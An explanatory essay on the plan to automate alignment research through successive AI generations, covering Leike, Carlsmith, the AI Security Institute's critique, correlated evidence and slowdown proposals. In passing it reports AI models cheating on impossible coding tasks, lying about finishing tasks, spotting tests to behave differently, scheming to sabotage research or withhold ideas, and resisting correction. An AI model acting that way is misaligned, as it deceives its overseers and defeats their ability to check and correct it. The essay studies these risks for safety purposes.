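Developers' most ambitious safety promise combines automated researchers with AI-assisted oversight. People would build an AI about as good at alignment research as they are, and check it while they can still follow its work. It would then help them align a slightly more capable successor, which would help align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Jan Leike set out the idea in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), a year before OpenAI made it the basis of its Superalignment project. The title borrows a business term for the simplest usable version of a product. Leike meant an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up the alignment of better ones.

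### The argument, step by step

The case for the plan runs roughly like this:

1. People can build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts.
2. They can tell whether that AI and its work are trustworthy, because they still understand what it does.
3. With their help, it can align a somewhat more capable AI and produce good evidence that it has succeeded.
4. Each later AI can do the same for its own successor.
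5. Alignment research goes fast enough at every stage to keep up with AI's growing abilities.

Therefore people can get an aligned superintelligence without working out how to align one themselves.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), compares this route with having humans do all the research. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research as well as an expert, so building an AI that can do this safely is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher, and they would then have much faster help with the remaining work.

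That is a good reason to prefer the staged route to the human one, but Carlsmith accepts that both could fail. In that case, he writes, people could refrain from building superintelligence, or try to improve human researchers, for example by running copies of human brains on computers. The comparison also depends on the helper being safe by the time people rely on it, which many critics of the plan doubt.

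By January 2026, Leike thought a human-level automated alignment researcher was close. He reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic and reading most of the transcripts from its tests. Claude models had also been passing the alignment team's interview on generating research ideas since early 2025. Anthropic's later experiments support his view for problems where agents can try to raise a score, but agents did badly on open-ended questions from Kirgis and colleagues.

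For the second step, Leike relies on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that this holds for many tasks, including alignment research. In 2026 he wrote that people will also be able to read what a human-level researcher does, because "it's our domain of expertise after all".

Carlsmith is less sure. When people judge a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They may lack that evidence about an AI, so they have to rely on the paper itself. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, so it is unclear who decides whether an AI has reached expert level.

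Leike's optimism came largely from tests in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. Early in 2025, newly trained models were cheating and deceiving so often that he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues. By November, Anthropic's models scored much better, and he thought this was due to fairly simple additions to their training. He called this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still understand what the models wrote. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. METR found in late 2026 that newer models are increasingly able to recognise alignment tests, which weakens his evidence.

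The third and fourth steps require that what people learn from one AI still holds for the next. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate and was until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, expects a sudden change once models pass human level. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that all the evidence so far comes from below that level. He also described a case where training failed to carry over: a Google DeepMind model from about 2022 had learned to answer factual questions without being racist, but when the team then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

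That was a weak model by present standards, and Irving concedes that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers are relying too heavily on this. His other example, from the board game Go, is closer to the staged plan. A program trained for long enough against one fixed opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent, but loses badly to strong players. An AI trained to satisfy a weaker overseer could go wrong in the same way.

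Carlsmith distinguishes expert-level AI from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure the research is safe or good. People could keep supervising even a superhuman researcher without slowing it down, by letting it work and stepping in only when they find a problem. How long they can keep doing so depends on what kinds of problem they can find.

### What people can check

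Carlsmith divides research by how people check it. In some fields they only have to see whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an explanation fits the data and predicts new results, or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can only think about the argument and debate it.

| How people check the work | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|
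| A score | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Experiment | Finding out which parts of a model produce a certain behaviour |
| Formal proof | Showing that an oversight method works in a simplified mathematical setting |
| Argument alone | Deciding whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe |

People have been good at judging experiments and proofs, but much worse at judging philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future, where disagreements can last for centuries. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating experimental alignment research first. The resulting AI researchers could test oversight methods on questions with known answers, study the inner workings of models at a very large scale, and look for signs of deception. Better checking methods would then make it safer to automate the research that rests on argument alone. He is cautiously optimistic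 that people can reach an expert-level AI without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

The division is less clear than the table suggests. One reader replied to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong with an example from biology. Published measurements of how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed differ widely, and someone who trusts only experiments might conclude that biology is messy. According to the reader, one of the measurements rested on a false assumption, and finding that out takes the kind of thinking that Carlsmith classes as conceptual. Alignment experiments can also rest on false assumptions, so an AI could run every experiment correctly and still mislead people.

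A worse possibility is scheming, in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming AI could sabotage its research results or hold back its best ideas. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and hoped that people could prevent or detect it in later ones. He also considered getting useful work out of a scheming AI, which he said "should scare us". This would require checks strong enough to catch deliberate sabotage, so he thought it more promising for experiments and proofs than for conceptual work.

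Leike admitted in January that Anthropic had made little progress on hard-to-supervise tasks, although its research on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. He suggested that researchers could work around the problem by turning vague goals into scores, letting agents try many ideas and keeping the best, or having agents repeat the most interesting results many times. He also said that choosing what to work on takes only a very small fraction of his team's time, so people could keep that task and still get much more done.

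How long an alignment research task takes is a poor guide to its importance, though. Deciding whether a test measures honesty may take an afternoon, and months of good engineering may depend on the answer.

### Undetected errors without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, including Irving, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the staged plan could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI schemes against it. In the plan they describe, people and the current AI, Agent N, study its successor, Agent N+1, and combine what they learn into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely Agent N+1 is to be free of hidden objectives. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

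Bowkis and colleagues worry that the research on aligning Agent N+1 might look convincing and the assessment might show low risk when both are wrong. If the researchers knew they had failed to find a way of aligning it, they could stop.

They blame tasks that are hard to supervise, especially two. One is deciding what a test shows about real behaviour. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how relevant the results are. The other is working out how strong the combined evidence is from many studies that share the same weaknesses.

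Human scientists make such mistakes too. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and it took new experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity to change their minds. That error lasted for decades without endangering anyone, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment, people may learn of the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

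Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* gives the partial reply that even without solving alignment, developers can build safeguards that catch a misaligned model and let them correct course, much as bumpers keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The strategy is meant for early systems, and it seems reasonable while a developer can still switch a model off and retrain it. Lermen doubts that developers could still do this with a strongly superhuman system, which might resist correction.

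Bowkis and colleagues also think AI's errors will be harder to catch than human ones, because training rewards an agent for work that reviewers approve. If reviewers notice faulty arithmetic but overlook badly chosen comparisons, training removes the faulty arithmetic and leaves the bad comparisons. A reader raised an early form of this objection in reply to Leike's 2022 post.

AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent testing a model for scheming might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model could infer from the name what the test was for. The model could also notice less obvious clues in places a human reviewer would never check. Later AIs might justify their methods with concepts that people cannot follow, and then reviewers could not find an error even if they knew where to look.

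Reviewers would also have far more to read. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Together they would produce roughly a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full time get through about 100 million words. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because reviewers could concentrate on finished papers instead of reading the agents' every thought. But at this scale, an AI would have to decide what goes into those papers.

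The paper is an argument, and nobody has yet shown that reviewed AI research contains more hidden errors than reviewed human research. Bowkis and colleagues do cite developers' tests from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished a task in 29 percent of samples. Reviewers can easily tell that a claim of success on an impossible coding task is false, but they don't know in advance whether an answer to a new research question is wrong.

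They suggest a more direct experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Planted errors may be unlike natural ones, but the experiment would at least show which review methods fail.

### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Mistakes in combining evidence can be large even when every study is correct. Suppose that people start with a 20 percent chance that a new model is unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies then find nothing wrong, and each one is good enough to halve the odds. If the studies are independent, they divide the odds by 2 ten times, or by 1,024:

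1/4 ÷ 1,024 = 1/4,096

The remaining chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.02 percent.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. After reading them, people still see a 10 percent chance that this is false. If it is false, the studies show nothing and the risk is still 20 percent:

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%

That is about 80 times the earlier figure. Nearly all of it comes from the one assumption, so more studies of the same kind hardly help.

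| Evidence | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No studies | 20% |
| Ten independent studies | 0.02% |
| Ten studies with a 10% chance that their shared assumption is false | 2.0% |
| Twenty such studies | 2.0% |
| Ten such studies, plus one that halves the odds without the assumption | 1.0% |
| Ten such studies, with doubt about the assumption reduced to 1% | 0.2% |

One study of a different kind is more useful here than ten more of the same kind, and testing the assumption they share is more useful still. This is a problem for automated research, which is best at producing more studies quickly. It also weakens Leike's suggestion that agents repeat their most interesting results. Repeating a study helps rule out chance results, but copies of the same model may all make the same assumption.

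All these numbers are invented, and in practice the 10 percent would be the hardest to estimate, since people can't easily put a probability on an assumption nobody has noticed. The plan also repeats the assessment for every new AI. If each stage independently had a 2 percent chance of approving an unsafe model, the chance of at least one mistake in ten stages would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

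Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of shared error. AI researchers may share training data and weights, human reviewers may share biases, and a whole field may rely on the same methods. Human science already has the last two problems, but its researchers aren't copies of one another. The Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* includes a related warning that today's safety techniques could all fail together for the same basic reasons.

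A reader replying to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, compared the problem to the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to default together using data from years when house prices only rose. Each model was sound for those years, but the investments as a whole were disastrous once prices fell.

### Will people trust the research too much?

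Another reader of the summary thought that Bowkis and colleagues worry too much about overconfidence, because people who know that AI-written research contains hidden errors will give it less weight. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones would. The plan would produce less progress than its supporters hope, but no one would deploy a dangerous model out of false confidence in the research.

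This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a reader who suspects a shared flaw in the ten studies correctly ends up at 2 percent. The disagreement is about how people will behave, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to discount too little. The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which METR criticised, is an example. Even if the reader discounts correctly, the usability claim is weaker, because research that people can't trust doesn't speed up their decisions much.

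A reader who tests robots and other physical machines replied that part of the problem is easier than it looks. Engineers in that field list the situations a machine must handle and measure how many they have tested, which replaces one vague judgement with many small ones. The reader conceded that this does not help with combining related evidence, and that it is still hard to deal with a model that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

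Training AI to do the judging well is difficult for the same reasons. Bowkis and colleagues consider training it on similar tasks with checkable answers and hoping the skill carries over to the harder task, but nobody can confirm that it has without being able to judge that task. Splitting a large judgement into smaller ones, as debate does, may help with each part, but existing methods have no good way to combine the parts when their errors are related.

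Formal proof could provide a different kind of check. In June 2026, Irving, his co-author Jacob Pfau and others announced Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate alignment research with much more mathematics than AI companies use. A program can check a proof, so Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments. By then, AI had refuted a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

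A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will describe simplified models of AI, so researchers will still have to test the conclusions on real systems. Using both proofs and tests should catch more mistakes than using either alone, because a false result would have to pass two different kinds of check. Two critics of automated alignment are investing heavily in it, which suggests that they see its problems as reasons to do it differently. Their announcement calls automated alignment "possible, if not necessarily in time".

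### Which research speeds up first

Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast, and some time later does the same for alignment research. In each month of the delay, capabilities research makes ten months of progress at today's pace and alignment research makes one. A two-year delay would put alignment research 18 years further behind. If alignment research sped up first, it would gain on capabilities research at the same rate.

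*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* attempts to predict which will come first by scoring five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. These include how quickly researchers can tell whether an idea worked, how much the work depends on new insights, and whether a lack of computing power holds it back. Higher scores mean that AI would speed up the area more easily. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

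The scores have no natural unit, and they come from about a week's work by one person, averaged with the opinions of three chatbots. The author asks readers to take the conclusions lightly. The model still helps identify what the disagreement depends on. Without the factor for feedback, the averages are almost equal, at 6.0 for capabilities and 5.9 for safety, so the prediction that capabilities research will speed up first depends mostly on the belief that its results are easier to check.

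Safety research did better on computing power, because many safety projects need more researchers rather than more chips. If this factor had more than twice its assigned weight, safety's overall score would catch up. Some areas break the general pattern. For example, testing models for dangerous abilities scored 5.93, ahead of improving pretraining methods at 5.37. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, mainly because the author thought it very hard to tell whether anyone was making progress. Irving would presumably score it higher because theorems can be proved, though a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is about the right thing.

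Alignment and capabilities research may well speed up together, partly because they involve a lot of the same programming. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make AI good at tasks that are hard to judge, such as business strategy or drug discovery, and Carlsmith expects some of what they learn to help alignment. Capabilities research may also need more creativity than people assume. One reader of the forecast pointed out that it covers improvements to present-day language models, not the kind of discovery that made them possible.

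Carlsmith nevertheless agreed, in reply to a comment on his essay, that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate. So far the only measured acceleration is in capabilities, where METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. Lermen expects any lead to grow because AI that improves AI research also improves its own successor. He models this as exponential growth, dC/dt = kC, where C is an AI's research ability and k is a constant. He acknowledges that the equation leaves out bottlenecks such as slow experiments and a shortage of chips.

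Developers can influence whether AI speeds up safety research before capabilities research. The forecast suggests that a company use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made alignment research ten times as fast, the company could do ten months' worth in that month. Researchers could also turn more safety problems into measurable ones and write detailed project plans for agents to carry out. The forecast acknowledges that much of this might also help capabilities research.

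### Slowing down so that safety can catch up

People can also make time by slowing the development of AI capabilities. Carlsmith considers this extremely important even if automated alignment research works, because rushing that research while AI is improving very quickly would be dangerous. Several proposals for a slowdown appeared in 2026, and their requirements differ considerably.

In June, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aircraft safety regulator. Developers would have to put their most capable models through technical tests for loss of control and automated AI research as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that AI is now advancing too fast for transparency rules alone to be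 enough. Testing slows development only when a model fails or has to wait for results. The tests would also have the same weaknesses as other evidence in an overall safety assessment.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. One of them was Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the first study of weak-to-strong supervision. He wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman, shaken by his company's agents breaking into Hugging Face, said that developers might have to set a slower pace so that society had time to protect itself. Giving society that time could justify a pause even if alignment research gained nothing from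 it.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down was "now", or some time in the past. Among other measures, he suggested moving staff and computing power to safety work and pausing for at least a few months before training an especially dangerous model. His reason, often missing from other proposals, was that the alignment methods that work may be two to ten times slower than the ones that don't, in which case no company in a close race would choose them.

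Irving thinks agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could be enough to bring about a slowdown. He agrees that it is hard for a company to act alone, and the usual objection is that it would lose its lead to less careful competitors. He admits that any agreement would affect companies unequally and that the world would miss some benefits of stronger models, but he considers that loss acceptable because businesses have barely begun to use the models they already have. It is still an open question whether governments could verify that Chinese and American companies were slowing down equally, and he says people will have to put up with some unfairness.

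Amodei's November proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, fits the staged plan most closely. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If the new model made alignment research five times as fast, 90 days would equal about 15 months of ordinary work. But the developer would have to give its alignment researchers the model and enough chips to use it, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it expected. The developer's other staff could also spend the same 90 days using older models to prepare the next training run.
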